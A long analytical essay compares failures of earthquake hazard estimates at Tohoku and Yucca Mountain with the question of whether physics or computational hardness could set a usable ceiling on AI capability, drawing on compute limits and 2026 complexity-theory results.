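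*Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it* (Stein, Geller and Liu, 2012) traces the low maximum to several mistakes that supported each other. The most important was a theory about which plate boundaries could produce giant earthquakes. In 1980, the seismologists Ruff and Kanamori compared the largest known earthquakes at the world's subduction zones, where one plate slides under another. Magnitude 9 earthquakes had happened only where the sinking plate was less than 80 million years old and moving faster than 50 mm a year. This made physical sense because a young plate is warm and buoyant, so it should press harder against the plate above, and fast movement should increase the friction. According to this theory, the plate under Tohoku was too old to produce a magnitude 9 earthquake.

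The available records contained no magnitude 9 earthquake off Tohoku, which seemed to confirm the theory. The known earthquakes accounted for much less than the plates' total movement, but seismologists assumed that the rest had happened without earthquakes.

The theory only summarized a short record. Magnitude 9 earthquakes happen about five times a century worldwide. If they were spread evenly over the 18 major subduction zones that Kagan and Jackson study, each zone would have one every 360 years. Even if every zone could produce one, about three-quarters would have none in a given century, and a pattern among the few that did could easily be a coincidence. EARTH Magazine's *Superquakes, supercycles, and global earthquake clustering* describes relationships of this kind as appealing but never really tested.

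In December 2004 a magnitude 9.3 earthquake struck off Sumatra, where the theory allowed about 8. Researchers then rechecked the pattern with better data on plate motion and older earthquakes, and it disappeared. Geologists had also reported in 2001 that a large tsunami struck the Tohoku coast in 869, and some villages there had old stone tablets warning people not to build below a certain point. Satellite measurements showed strain building up between the plates much faster than it would if they were mostly slipping past each other without earthquakes. The government had not added these findings to its map by 2011.

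Kagan and Jackson argue that even a simple statistical test would have exposed the problem. Their fit to the regional catalogue from before the earthquake gave a lower bound of about 8.2 for the maximum magnitude, already above the official figure, but no upper bound. A catalogue can therefore show that an assumed maximum is too low, but not that it is high enough.

They prefer a method based on plate movement. With b equal to 1, earthquakes become ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude, but each has about 32 times the seismic moment. Raising Mmax by one unit therefore roughly triples the total moment that earthquakes release. If earthquakes up to magnitude 8 account for only a third of the plates' movement, then either the other two-thirds happens without earthquakes or Mmax is about 9. At the Kurile trench, just north of Japan, seismologists assumed that the rest happened without earthquakes.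 They later found deposits from ancient tsunamis that only much larger earthquakes could explain.

For subduction zones in general, this method gives an upper magnitude of about 9.0 to 9.7. It is imprecise, since doubling an uncertain input such as the fault's width changes the answer by about 0.6. Kagan and Jackson were also defending their own earlier work, but they had published estimates of 8.5 or more well before 2011. A maximum of 7.7 would have been very hard to reconcile with any of these estimates.

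On 11 March 2011 five segments broke together in a magnitude 9 earthquake, which released about 150 times the energy of the expected magnitude 7.5 earthquake. Longer ruptures usually slip further, and Stein and colleagues note that a tsunami's greatest height on land is typically about twice the slip. The tsunami went over sea walls 10 m high and killed more than 19,000 people. The operator of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant had prepared for a tsunami of about 6 m, but this one was about 14 m. It flooded the backup power supplies, and three reactors melted down.

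The defences may also have made some people less careful. The tsunami broke Kamaishi's $1.6 billion breakwater and killed 935 people in the city. Many of them could have left after the warning but stayed because they believed they were safe.

### Other ways to be wrong

A wrong theory about how large earthquakes can get, as at Tohoku, is particularly dangerous because it gives people a reason to ignore warnings. A more ordinary mistake is to overlook an earthquake source. The 1967 Koyna earthquake struck a dam in India's lowest hazard zone. Before 1986, a list of earthquake sources in the Netherlands would probably not have included a gas field. Studying the known faults more carefully would not have helped in either case.

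Even an analyst who gets the magnitude nearly right can badly underestimate the shaking. In July 2007, a magnitude 6.8 earthquake struck near Japan's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant. Kijko notes that most of the country's nuclear plants were built to withstand magnitude 6.5, and quotes international experts who found that the shaking "very significantly exceeded" the level estimated in the design.

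The extra 0.3 magnitude units can't explain most of the excess shaking. At a given distance, one full unit multiplies the peak acceleration by about two or three, so 0.3 units would add perhaps 20 to 40%. The foundation of reactor 1 shook at about 0.69g, roughly two and a half times its design value of 0.28g, while reactor 6, on the same site, shook only about half as hard. A higher design percentile allows for scatter like this and would have helped much more than a higher maximum magnitude.

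### Why some structures survived

The earthquake at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa caused a fire and small radioactive leaks, but the reactors that were running shut down safely. Several large dams have survived much stronger shaking than their designers planned for. In June 1990, a magnitude 7.4 earthquake struck very close to Sefid Rud, a 106 m high concrete buttress dam in Iran. The dam was designed for 0.25g, and engineers later estimated that it had experienced about 0.7g. It cracked near the top but held. The Wenchuan earthquake of 2008 struck an area of China that hazard maps had shown as relatively safe, and shook the Zipingpu dam well beyond its design value of 0.26g. The dam's crest sank more than half a metre and its concrete face cracked.

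These dams were stronger than their design figures indicate. Older design methods treated the earthquake as a steady sideways push, while real peaks last a fraction of a second and then reverse, often before a heavy structure has moved far. Engineers also tend to assume that materials are weaker than they are. A rockfill dam like Zipingpu can settle a good deal without letting the water through. Zipingpu was also lucky that its reservoir was low at the time.

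This kind of reserve protects a structure only if the structure fails gradually. Sea walls and backup generators have much less reserve against flooding. A 10 m wall keeps out almost all of a 9 m wave, but a 14 m wave goes over it however strong the concrete is.

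## When has a physical limit corrected a statistical extrapolation?

The clearest case is Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the US government planned to bury its most radioactive waste. When analysts extended a 1998 earthquake study of the site to extremely rare events, it predicted shaking several times stronger than almost anything on record. Researchers then worked out how hard the rock could shake and found that the highest predictions were almost certainly impossible. The physical limit was only part of the correction, since newer earthquake data and some very old rocks also indicated that the estimates were too high.

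### How the study reached 11 g

Federal rules required the Department of Energy to consider any event with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in 10,000 years, which is a 1 in 100 million chance each year. The 1998 study used probabilistic hazard analysis, which adds up the chance of strong shaking from every possible earthquake. Its experts were mainly interested in events with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year, so extending their models to 1 in 100 million meant using them for probabilities 10,000 times lower than they had planned.

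Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues (2013), in *Extreme Ground Motions and Yucca Mountain*, give the results for a hypothetical outcrop of hard rock:

| Annual chance of exceedance | Peak acceleration | Peak velocity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 3 g | 3 m/s |
| 1 in 10 million | 6 g | 6.5 m/s |
| 1 in 100 million | 11 g | 13 m/s |

Peak velocity is the fastest the ground moves during an earthquake, and it largely determines how much the shaking strains the rock around a tunnel. In a collection of more than 100,000 earthquake recordings, only one had a peak acceleration above 2 g, and only two had a peak velocity above 2 m/s. The highest velocity was 3.2 m/s.

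Large earthquakes happen near Yucca Mountain only about once in 50,000 to 100,000 years, so asking about a 100-million-year event means asking for the strongest shaking from one or two thousand such earthquakes. That question makes sense even though the mountain is only about 10 million years old. Using newer data, Hanks and colleagues put this shaking at about 1.2 or 1.3 m/s at the depth of the repository.

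The 1998 study got a much higher answer because its experts modeled the scatter in shaking between similar earthquakes with a lognormal distribution (a bell curve for the logarithm of the shaking) that had no upper limit. A small change in the width of such a curve greatly changes the probabilities far into the tail. The table starts from a simple model in the 2013 review, with one large earthquake nearby every 30,000 years and a median peak velocity of 0.125 m/s at the repository. The review uses a standard deviation of 0.7 in natural logarithms, and the last column uses 1.0 instead.

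| Annual chance of exceedance | Scatter of 0.7 | Scatter of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.18 m/s | 0.21 m/s |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.47 m/s | 0.82 m/s |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.4 m/s | 3.9 m/s |

The two curves are almost the same at a probability of 1 in 100,000, but at 1 in 100 million the wider curve gives nearly three times the velocity.

Averaging the experts made this worse. If six experts think that some level of shaking has an annual chance of 1 in 100 million, and a seventh thinks it is 1 in a million, the average is about 1 in 6.6 million, or 15 times what the six believe. *Report of the Workshop on Extreme Ground Motions at Yucca Mountain* (Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2006) describes a similar case. Late in the study, one of the seven ground-motion experts greatly widened his uncertainty for nearby earthquakes, partly because the models predicted shaking that should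 have toppled some balanced rocks that were still standing. That was a reason to lower the estimates, but he widened the range equally in both directions. His estimates then contributed about half of the estimated acceleration hazard at an annual chance of 1 in a million.

### Cutting off the tail

Analysts often cut off an endless tail at two or three standard deviations. Hanks and colleagues found no justification for this, because recorded velocities follow the lognormal curve to at least three standard deviations. An analysis at the 2004 workshop also found that a cut at three standard deviations would have had no significant effect on the 1-in-100-million estimate.

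A better statistical curve might have helped more. *Yucca Mountain Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Stamatakos, 2017) describes a study of aftershocks from Taiwan's 1999 Chi-Chi earthquake, in which the lognormal curve predicted too many very high accelerations. Fitting a separate curve to the tail gave considerably lower estimates for rare events. But this was still an extrapolation, and it relied on aftershocks from a single earthquake.

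Some people on the project argued that the cause of the extreme values didn't matter as long as the repository could tolerate them. Leon Reiter of the US Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board disagreed at the workshop, arguing that unrealistic shaking estimates could raise costs, give engineers a false picture of how the repository would behave, and make people trust the science less. He was probably right, since a safety assessment dominated by an impossible earthquake may distract engineers from real weaknesses.

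In February 2005, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Evaluation of Nevada Test Site Ground Motion and Rock Property Data* reported that there was still no generally accepted method for bounding the shaking. The Department of Energy had set up a committee on the problem in 2003 and then paid for a five-year research programme at $1 million a year.

### The most the rock can deliver

Seismologists usually treat rock as perfectly elastic, which means that doubling the strength of the source doubles the shaking, with no maximum. Real shaking has a maximum only because rock breaks, crushes or slides when the stress gets too high, and this absorbs energy.

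Andrews, in *Deterministic Modeling of Physically-Limited Ground Motion*, a short paper for the workshop, based his limit on two principles. A fault can release only the stress stored in it, and a wave can carry only as much stress as the rock can bear. For a shear wave, which moves the ground from side to side, the second principle gives

maximum velocity = shear strength / (density × wave speed)

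For example, rock with a shear strength of 10 megapascals, a density of 2,200 kg per cubic metre and a wave speed of 1,900 m/s could carry ground motion of at most about 2.4 m/s. These values are illustrative, and the formula isn't enough for a real site because reflected waves can add together and other kinds of wave behave differently. Andrews therefore simulated an entire earthquake.

He chose the Solitario Canyon fault, about 1 km from the repository, and took the starting stress from borehole measurements. In the simulation, friction on the fault falls from 0.7 to 0.1 once it begins to slip, which releases nearly all the stored stress and moves the two sides of the fault 15 m past each other. The largest known earthquake at Yucca Mountain, about 77,000 years ago, moved the ground by a combined 2.7 m, and no known earthquake on this type of fault has reached 7.5 m.

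Andrews, Hanks and Whitney published the full calculation in *Physical limits on ground motion at Yucca Mountain* (2007). They looked for the rupture speeds at which waves from all parts of the fault would reinforce each other most at the repository. The maximum horizontal ground velocity was 3.6 m/s, below the 1998 study's mean prediction at annual probabilities under 1 in a million. The 2013 review later put the crossing point at an annual probability of about 3 in 10 million.

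About 20 other scientists ran simplified versions of the earthquake on different computer codes and got similar answers. But their three-dimensional simulations gave only about 0.6 times the velocity of the two-dimensional ones, so the original limit may be too high.

This agreement shows that the codes solve the same equations correctly, but the equations could still describe the fault badly. Walter Silva, a seismologist advising the project, objected that nobody had tested the model against a real earthquake. Andrews had also admitted that little was known about limits on stress release, and that he had chosen the friction value of 0.1 arbitrarily. With zero friction and the most extreme starting stress, velocities could be about a third higher, rising from 3.6 m/s to about 4.8 m/s. The limit is therefore approximate, but even if it were doubled, it would still be well below the 1998 study's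 1-in-100-million value, which is about 11 m/s after adjustment to the repository's depth.

### Rocks that are still intact

The rock inside the mountain provided a different kind of evidence about past shaking. Most of the waste tunnels were to run through a layer of volcanic rock full of cavities, left by gas bubbles when the rock cooled about 12.8 million years ago. The cavities weaken the rock, so strong shaking should have collapsed some of them and opened cracks between them. Geologists found no such damage in the exploratory tunnels. Engineers crushed samples up to 288 mm across to find out how much strain the rock could take, then calculated the ground velocity that would cause that strain. The most likely values were about 1.7 m/s assuming weaker rock properties and 3.2 m/s assuming stronger ones.

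Balanced rocks provide a similar test for gentler shaking. Researchers have found about 100 on the mountain's west face and calculated how much shaking would topple nine of them. They also estimated how long each had been this fragile by measuring chlorine-36, which builds up in rock exposed to cosmic rays. Tripod, a wobbly stack about 1.5 m tall, has probably been fragile for 60,000 to 75,000 years.

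Hanks and colleagues used the rock's survival to test the 1998 study. According to the study's mean hazard curve, the weaker version of the cavity-filled rock should have been damaged about 54 times in 12 million years. If damage happens at random and averages three events over that period, there is a 5% chance of none. So even if the rock's survival was a 1-in-20 chance, the study's rate must be about 18 times too high.

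| Evidence | Time in fragile state | Velocity it tests | How many times too high the 1998 rate is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Len, a stack of rocks | 63,000–77,000 years | 0.16 m/s | 5–7 |
| Tripod | 60,000–75,000 years | 0.22 m/s | 22–27 |
| Nichole, a balanced rock | 180,000 years or more | 0.31 m/s | 35–39 |
| Cavity-filled rock, weaker properties | 12 million years | 1.7 m/s | 18 |
| Cavity-filled rock, stronger properties | 12 million years | 2.8 m/s | 2.7 |

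The evidence from the balanced rocks is weakest on their ages. Erosion makes a rock more fragile over time, so a rock may have been exposed for far longer than it has been easy to topple. Layers of desert varnish, a natural coating, give a minimum age of only about 15,000 years. If that were the true age, the rocks would not contradict the 1998 study.

Nuclear tests provide a check that doesn't depend on these ages. Underground explosions on Pahute Mesa, about 50 km north of Yucca Mountain, produced ground accelerations of 5 to 10 g and velocities of 5 to 10 m/s at close range. One test, Rickey, knocked 2 to 4 m off the face of a ridge, as much as ordinary erosion removes from Yucca Mountain's cliffs in 200,000 to 400,000 years. Similar shaking at Yucca Mountain should have covered its lower slopes with boulders. Researchers counted the boulders there and found less than half the volume that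 ordinary erosion should have produced in 100,000 years. Explosions and earthquakes shake the ground differently, but the contrast would be hard to explain if Yucca Mountain had recently experienced such violent motion.

### Cannot happen and has not happened

A physical limit is a level of shaking that no earthquake can ever exceed at a site. An unexceeded level is one that no earthquake has exceeded there for a known time, though a future one could. The Department of Energy did not keep the two fully separate. Its contractor's report, *Peak Ground Velocities for Seismic Events at Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2005), used the intact rock to set a bound on future shaking, but acknowledged that 12.8 million years without damage did not rule out stronger shaking later.

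A record of 12.8 million years is too short for the event that the rules were concerned with. If damaging shaking had an annual chance of 1 in 100 million, there would still be an 88% chance of none in that time. The intact rock supports, with 95% confidence, an upper bound on the annual chance of about 1 in 4 million. Lowering that bound to 1 in 100 million requires either more extrapolation or a physical argument.

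The same rock might also physically limit the shaking, because breaking it would absorb energy from the waves passing through. Preliminary calculations at the 2004 workshop suggested that it could not transmit ground velocities above about 3 m/s, however strong the shaking below. That would be a true limit, whereas the absence of past damage shows only that shaking strong enough to break the rock has not occurred for a very long time.

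*Supplemental Earthquake Ground Motion Input for a Geologic Repository at Yucca Mountain* (2008) describes workshops the department held to better estimate what was possible. The department asked seismologists for the most extreme stress drop, the fall in stress on a fault as it slips. Silva calculated that the study's rarest shaking would require a stress drop of about 2,500 bars, compared with a typical value of about 65 for large earthquakes. Gail Atkinson believed that a physical limit existed but saw no defensible basis for putting a number on it. The department settled on a range of extreme values, based on laboratory experiments, earthquake data and expert judgement, and used it to lower the hazard curve. This reduced the estimates for rare events more than the evidence from the intact rock did.

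The official correction therefore did not rely directly on the 3.6 m/s limit, which the 2008 report mentions only among other studies. It used similar physics, but with a range of judgements instead of a single maximum. The report stressed that the correction was not meant to "cap" the shaking.

### What the 2013 review concluded

Hanks and colleagues concluded that the 1998 mean curve significantly overstated the hazard, even at annual probabilities of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, where a limit of 3.6 m/s is irrelevant. The main cause in that range was that the older models predicted too much shaking from a typical earthquake. Newer models, based on many more recordings, gave lower values. New data therefore corrected much of the curve, and the physical limit mattered only for the rarest events.

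The 1998 study's median curve stayed below the limit down to 1 in 100 million, so about half of its ground-motion models were compatible with the limit. The mean was much higher because a few models with very wide scatter dominated it.

The review did not settle questions about the stress on the fault before an earthquake, the friction once it slips, the structure of the rock, or how much energy the rock absorbs as it fails. It was not fully independent, because Hanks and Whitney had helped calculate the limit. By 2013, nobody had used the research to redo the full hazard study, and the reviewers thought the repository's future looked bleak.

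### What made the limit useful

Four conditions made this limit useful, and a proposed limit on AI capability would probably have to meet them too.

The physical limit was based on stress measured in boreholes and rock strength measured in laboratories, so a critic could check the inputs or repeat the tests. The most uncertain input was the friction during a huge earthquake, which nobody had measured.

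Andrews's limit did not depend on the earthquake record, and would change only if the stress, the rock or the physics turned out to be different. At the workshop, the seismologist Art McGarr proposed a worst case of about 2 m/s, based partly on the largest velocities that instruments had recorded near faults. But one instrument had already recorded 2.6 m/s in the Chi-Chi earthquake.

The physical limit applied to shaking, which is what could damage the waste containers and tunnels. The 1998 study had already limited the size of earthquakes, with the largest on nearby faults at about magnitude 6.6 to 7.0, but it still predicted shaking of 11 g because it set no limit on the shaking itself.

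Finally, the horizontal limit of 3.6 m/s was low enough that it could change the assessment of whether the buried waste would stay safe for 10,000 years. It could not change the design of the facilities. Wong, Quittmeyer and colleagues explain in *Evaluating the Seismic Hazards and Developing Design Ground Motions for Yucca Mountain* that engineers designed these for shaking with an annual chance of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000, and checked them at 1 in 10,000, where the peak velocity in the tunnels was only 0.41 m/s. The 2007 calculation also gave a limit of 5.7 m/s for vertical motion, but this was higher than the 1998 study's vertical predictions down to an annual chance of 1 in 100 million, so it did not correct them.

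## Do physics or mathematics set a usable ceiling on AI capability?

Physics and mathematics probably don't set a usable ceiling on AI capability, except for a few narrow tasks. Physics limits how much computing anyone can do with a given amount of energy, and mathematicians have proved that no computer can solve certain problems. But the physical limits are too high to help a company choose its safeguards, and an AI system could do a great deal of harm without solving any of those problems.

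Judged by the four conditions that made the Yucca Mountain limit useful, the main candidates for AI do much worse:

| Candidate | Can critics check the inputs? | Independent of past results? | Limits what does the harm? | Low enough to matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy needed for computing | Mostly | Yes | No | No |
| Power and time for one training run | Mostly | Yes | No | For a year or two |
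| Proved limits of computation | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Rarely |
| Conjectured limits of computation | Partly | No | Rarely | Rarely |
| Unpredictability of chaotic systems | Partly | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes |

### The energy cost of computing

Erasing information produces heat. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the least energy a computer can use for each bit it erases:

minimum energy = k × T × ln 2

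Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the computer's temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature the minimum is about 3×10⁻²¹ joules per bit, so one joule can erase at most about 3×10²⁰ bits.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a note from a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, uses this limit to estimate how much more energy-efficient AI chips could get. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers to get a third erases at least 8 of the 16 input bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. At 10 bits per multiplication, a chip could do at most 3×10¹⁹ operations per joule. Chips did about 10¹³ when the note came out, so they could improve by a factor of about 3 million.

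The physics here is well established and doesn't depend on experience with AI systems. The allowance of 10 bits is a rough guess, but a tenfold error would only change the 6.5 to 5.5 or 7.5. A more serious gap is that Landauer's limit covers only operations that lose information. A reversible computer, which would keep enough information to run every step backwards, could in theory use less energy, although nobody has a practical one. Forethought also cites an estimate that today's type of chip could improve by only about 200 times. That limit is much nearer, but it would not apply to a different type of chip.

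Better chips are only one way to get more out of AI training. Researchers often measure progress by effective compute, which is the amount of training computation multiplied by the gain from better software. Forethought estimates how far each part could go:

| Source of improvement | Room to grow | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 factors of ten | Comparison with human learning, plus guesses |
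| Chip efficiency | 6 factors of ten | Landauer's limit |
| Chip production, using energy on Earth | 5 factors of ten | 100 times AI's share of electricity, 3,000 times the energy supply |
| Chip production, using all the Sun's light | 9 more | Total output of the Sun |

Software alone gives 12 factors of ten, and adding chip efficiency raises the total to 18. Adding chip production raises it to 23 with energy collected on Earth, or 32 with all the Sun's light.

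The software figure is the largest in the table and depends least on physics. Forethought estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations, and assumed that training a then-hypothetical GPT-6 would take 10²⁹. If the model's operations were about as useful as a person's, training could become at least five orders of magnitude more efficient. People are probably not the best possible learners, since they spend little of their lives studying and evolution had to work within biological constraints. Forethought therefore adds another four to ten orders of magnitude for better data and algorithms, which gives a total of nine to 15, with 12 in the middle.

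The comparison with people can show that a certain efficiency is achievable, but not that it is the limit, just as the largest earthquake on record can't rule out a larger one. The extra four to ten factors of ten are guesswork. Forethought itself labels the note as rough and says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions. Its longer paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), puts the remaining room for software improvement at 6 to 16 factors of ten, counting from the point at which AI can do all AI research. The paper calls this estimate especially uncertain and says of its results, "we don't put much faith in the specific numbers".

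Even if a company accepted 12 factors of ten as the maximum, that limit wouldn't help it decide how strong the safeguards on its next model should be, because it is a trillion times today's effective compute. A dam engineer would have the same problem with a flood limit a trillion times the largest flood on record. By the longer paper's estimate, effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that pace, AI would reach this ceiling in about 12 years and the highest ceiling in about 32. The physical limit at Yucca Mountain corrected the extrapolation because it was lower, whereas for AI the extrapolation stays below the limit for as far ahead as most people plan.

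The energy limit rules out infinite progress. In simple models of AI systems that improve themselves, capability can go to infinity in a finite time, which Forethought dismisses as implausible because physical limits must eventually stop it. But a huge amount of progress could come first. The longer paper cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, of what six factors of ten might mean, which is half the number of factors of ten in the lowest ceiling. He estimates that a company could run 1,000 times as many copies of its AI, each thinking four times faster and significantly more capable.

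### From computation to capability

Even a low and certain limit on computation would not limit capability without a law connecting the two. Earthquake engineers have something close to such a law in the formulas they use to estimate the shaking at a dam from the size of a fault, but nobody has an equivalent for AI.

More training computation generally produces a more capable model, but the amount needed for a given capability changes over time. A 2026 post in Gradient Updates, a newsletter from the AI trends research group Epoch AI, compares two OpenAI models trained with the same amount of computation. The newer one, gpt-oss-20b, does substantially better than GPT-3 on a large multiple-choice exam. The post's best estimate is that better software cuts the computation needed for a given capability about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

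A ceiling on training computation would not by itself cap effective compute. If training computation stayed constant for three years, effective compute would still grow about 1,000-fold on the best guess, with an 80% range of 8-fold to 125,000-fold.

The gain from software may depend on scale. An experiment described in the same post compared transformers, the design behind current chatbots, with an older type of neural network. The transformers needed 6.3 times less computation at a small scale and 26 times less at a scale 30 times larger. Extending that trend to 10²³ operations gives a saving of more than 20,000 times, but 10²³ is five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiment. An estimate of effective compute also isn't enough to predict which tasks a model will be able to do. That prediction has to rely on test results, which come from past models.

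### What limits a single training run

A developer planning next year's model faces much nearer limits, because it has only so much electricity, so many chips and so much time. The most computation it can use is

computation = power × operations per joule × time

A hypothetical data centre with a gigawatt of power, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, could perform about 1.3×10²⁹ operations in five months at 10¹³ operations per joule. A real training run would perform fewer, because chips spend time waiting for data and cooling uses some of the power. The calculation therefore gives an upper limit on operations. An outsider could check the power supply and the chips, and the limit does not depend on how earlier models performed.

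A developer could raise the total by training for longer, but software progress limits how long a run is worthwhile. Suppose software improves tenfold a year, and each run uses the best software available when it starts. A run of t years that has to finish on a fixed date gets computation in proportion to t, but its software is out of date by a factor of 10^t. Effective compute is therefore proportional to t × 10^(−t), which is greatest when t is 1/ln 10 years, or about five months. If software improves only twofold a year, the best length is about 17 months, and if it improves fiftyfold, about three months. Developers can update their methods partway through a run, so this is a reason to keep runs short, not a strict limit.

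The supply of chips is fixed in the short run because new factories take years to build. The amount of text people have written is also limited, but developers have found ways to make more data. The Epoch post describes a shift from raw web pages to heavily processed and often artificial data, and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data.

These constraints rule out some sudden jumps. A run with 1,000 times the power of the illustrative data centre would need 1,000 gigawatts, roughly a quarter of the electricity the world generates. No developer could obtain that much power next year. As with earthquakes, it is easier to state a limit for a short period than for all time.

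A power limit is still a limit on computation rather than capability. According to Epoch AI's Gradient Updates, capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation. A developer can also train a small model to imitate a larger one. In an early example, the small model kept 97% of the larger one's capabilities with about 3% of the computation. In both cases, a power limit would probably not have kept models weak.

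### Three hardness hypotheses and one bad month

Some people think mathematics is a better basis for a ceiling than physics. Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, argues that computational hardness is a more reliable guide than "intelligence" to what AI can and cannot do, because only hardness has a technical definition. Hardness is how fast the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets larger.

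*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. It is easy to check a proposed group but very hard to find one, and nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every possible group. The P versus NP problem asks whether every problem whose answers are easy to check can also be solved fast, where "fast" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most experts believe the answer is no (P ≠ NP), but the question was still open in early December 2026.

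Researchers also made more precise guesses about how hard particular problems are. One of the best known concerned 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with n variables that can each be true or false. The puzzle is a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is true, or C is false", and a solution has to meet all of them. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. Cleverer methods are faster, but under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, every method takes at least

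2^(c × n) steps

for some fixed c greater than zero. If that were true, the work would keep doubling each time the puzzle grew by a fixed number of variables.

In October 2026, AI systems at two companies proved that the exponential time hypothesis is false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that OpenAI's algorithm reduces the exponent in the running time from a multiple of n to a multiple of n × log log n / √(log n), which eventually falls below c × n however small c is. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed within a day or so. One of Anthropic's internal models had found the core of that paper's algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

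Two more hypotheses were disproved the same month. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network. For n numbers or n points, the textbook methods take about n² and n³ steps, and many researchers believed that no method could improve on those exponents. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered them to 1.9992 and 2.9995, using an algorithm that Anthropic's model Claude had discovered.

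The evidence for all three hypotheses was mostly that many clever people had tried to find faster methods and failed. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes a note Gasarch wrote two years earlier on why he believed them. His reasons were the failed attempts, which he said were not mathematical evidence, and his own opinion. He wished for a theorem like the one behind P ≠ NP, which shows that a fast method for 3-SAT would give fast methods for everything in NP.

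Researchers had found some further support by showing that many other problems were at least as hard as these, so a faster method for one of those would also have disproved a hypothesis. Alman and Vassilevska Williams write that one such problem, which involves finding triangles in a network, had a reputation as one of the most reliably hard in the field. But this evidence still consisted of failed attempts, just on more problems. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had themselves tried an approach similar to the one that worked, using different algebraic identities, and failed.

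A hardness hypothesis of this kind therefore depends on past results, as the official maximum for Tohoku did. Gasarch now suggests new conjectures with exponents of 1.5 and 2.5, which he expects to last until AI disproves them. The Dutch meteorological institute revised its maximum magnitude for Groningen in much the same way.

Not every conjecture was disproved. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, reports that OpenAI proved the Unique Games Conjecture in the same month, which supports a family of hardness results. He also notes that OpenAI's system solved fewer than 10% of the problems it attempted. Some of the remaining conjectures are presumably true, but someone designing a safeguard can't tell which and has to assign each a probability. Scott Aaronson, a prominent complexity theorist, does this explicitly in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). He lowered his confidence in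 P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the Exponential Time Hypothesis was disproved, then raised it to 96% after a related proof in November. The remaining 4% chance that P ≠ NP is false is small for a famous conjecture, but it would be an alarming probability of failure for a dam.

### Faster only on impossible inputs

None of these refutations made computers noticeably better at anything. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm does nothing cleverer than try every combination until the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses (the individual conditions). The observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms, so the algorithm is an exhaustive search on any puzzle that fits in a computer.

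The improvement to 3SUM is almost as small. For a list of a million numbers, an exponent of 1.9992 instead of 2 saves about 1% of the steps, before counting any extra work the new method requires. The list would need about 10³⁷⁶ entries for the new exponent to halve the number of steps.

This is good news for anyone who relies on such problems being hard in practice, but it weakens the case for hardness as a ceiling on AI. If a limit can fail without changing what computers can do with real inputs, it probably wasn't holding them back. Computational Complexity also notes that the new algorithm doesn't help with other famous hard problems, such as finding the shortest tour through n cities, for which the best exact methods still take about 2ⁿ steps.

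### What mathematicians have proved

Proved limits are much firmer. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program, including any future AI system, can correctly determine for every program whether that program will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could do this. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of whatever H predicts. H would be wrong about D, so H can't exist.

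It also limits the people testing AI systems. By a similar argument, no procedure can determine for every program whether it will ever do some specified harmful thing. But neither result prevents a tester, or an AI system, from getting the right answer for most programs that people actually write.

The time hierarchy theorems of the 1960s show that computers with more time can solve more problems. For example, some problems can be solved in about n³ steps but not in n², where n is the length of the input. The proofs use artificial problems about running other programs, but mathematicians have extended the results to a few familiar problems. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that computing perfect play in chess, on boards of any size, takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the board.

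This is a proved limit on a task that people care about, yet computers have been beating world chess champions since 1997. The limit concerns perfect play on very large boards, such as one with a million squares, while a chess program only has to play better than its opponent on a board of 64.

Newer results have the same difficulty. In November 2026 Anthropic proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. It concerns the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), calculating the permanent of an n × n table by addition and multiplication takes at least

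2^(a constant × (log n)^(4/3)) steps

which eventually exceeds any fixed power of n. If the constant is 1 and the logarithm is to base 2, this comes to about 3 million steps for a table with 1,000 rows, which a laptop could do almost instantly. The best known method takes around 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The proved limit is far below what anyone can actually do, so it is a limit in the right direction but not a very useful one. Fortnow also explains that the proof does not settle P versus NP, because ordinary programs can do more than add and multiply.

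Proofs of this kind hold only for the type of computation they cover. Mathematicians had already proved that finding all shortest paths takes about n³ steps for programs that can only add distances and pick the smaller of two. Alman and Vassilevska Williams got below n³ without contradicting this, because their method first removes the distances and then counts triangles by multiplying tables of whole numbers. An AI developer who relied on such a proof would have to check that no system could use a method the proof doesn't cover.

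### The worst case and the usual case

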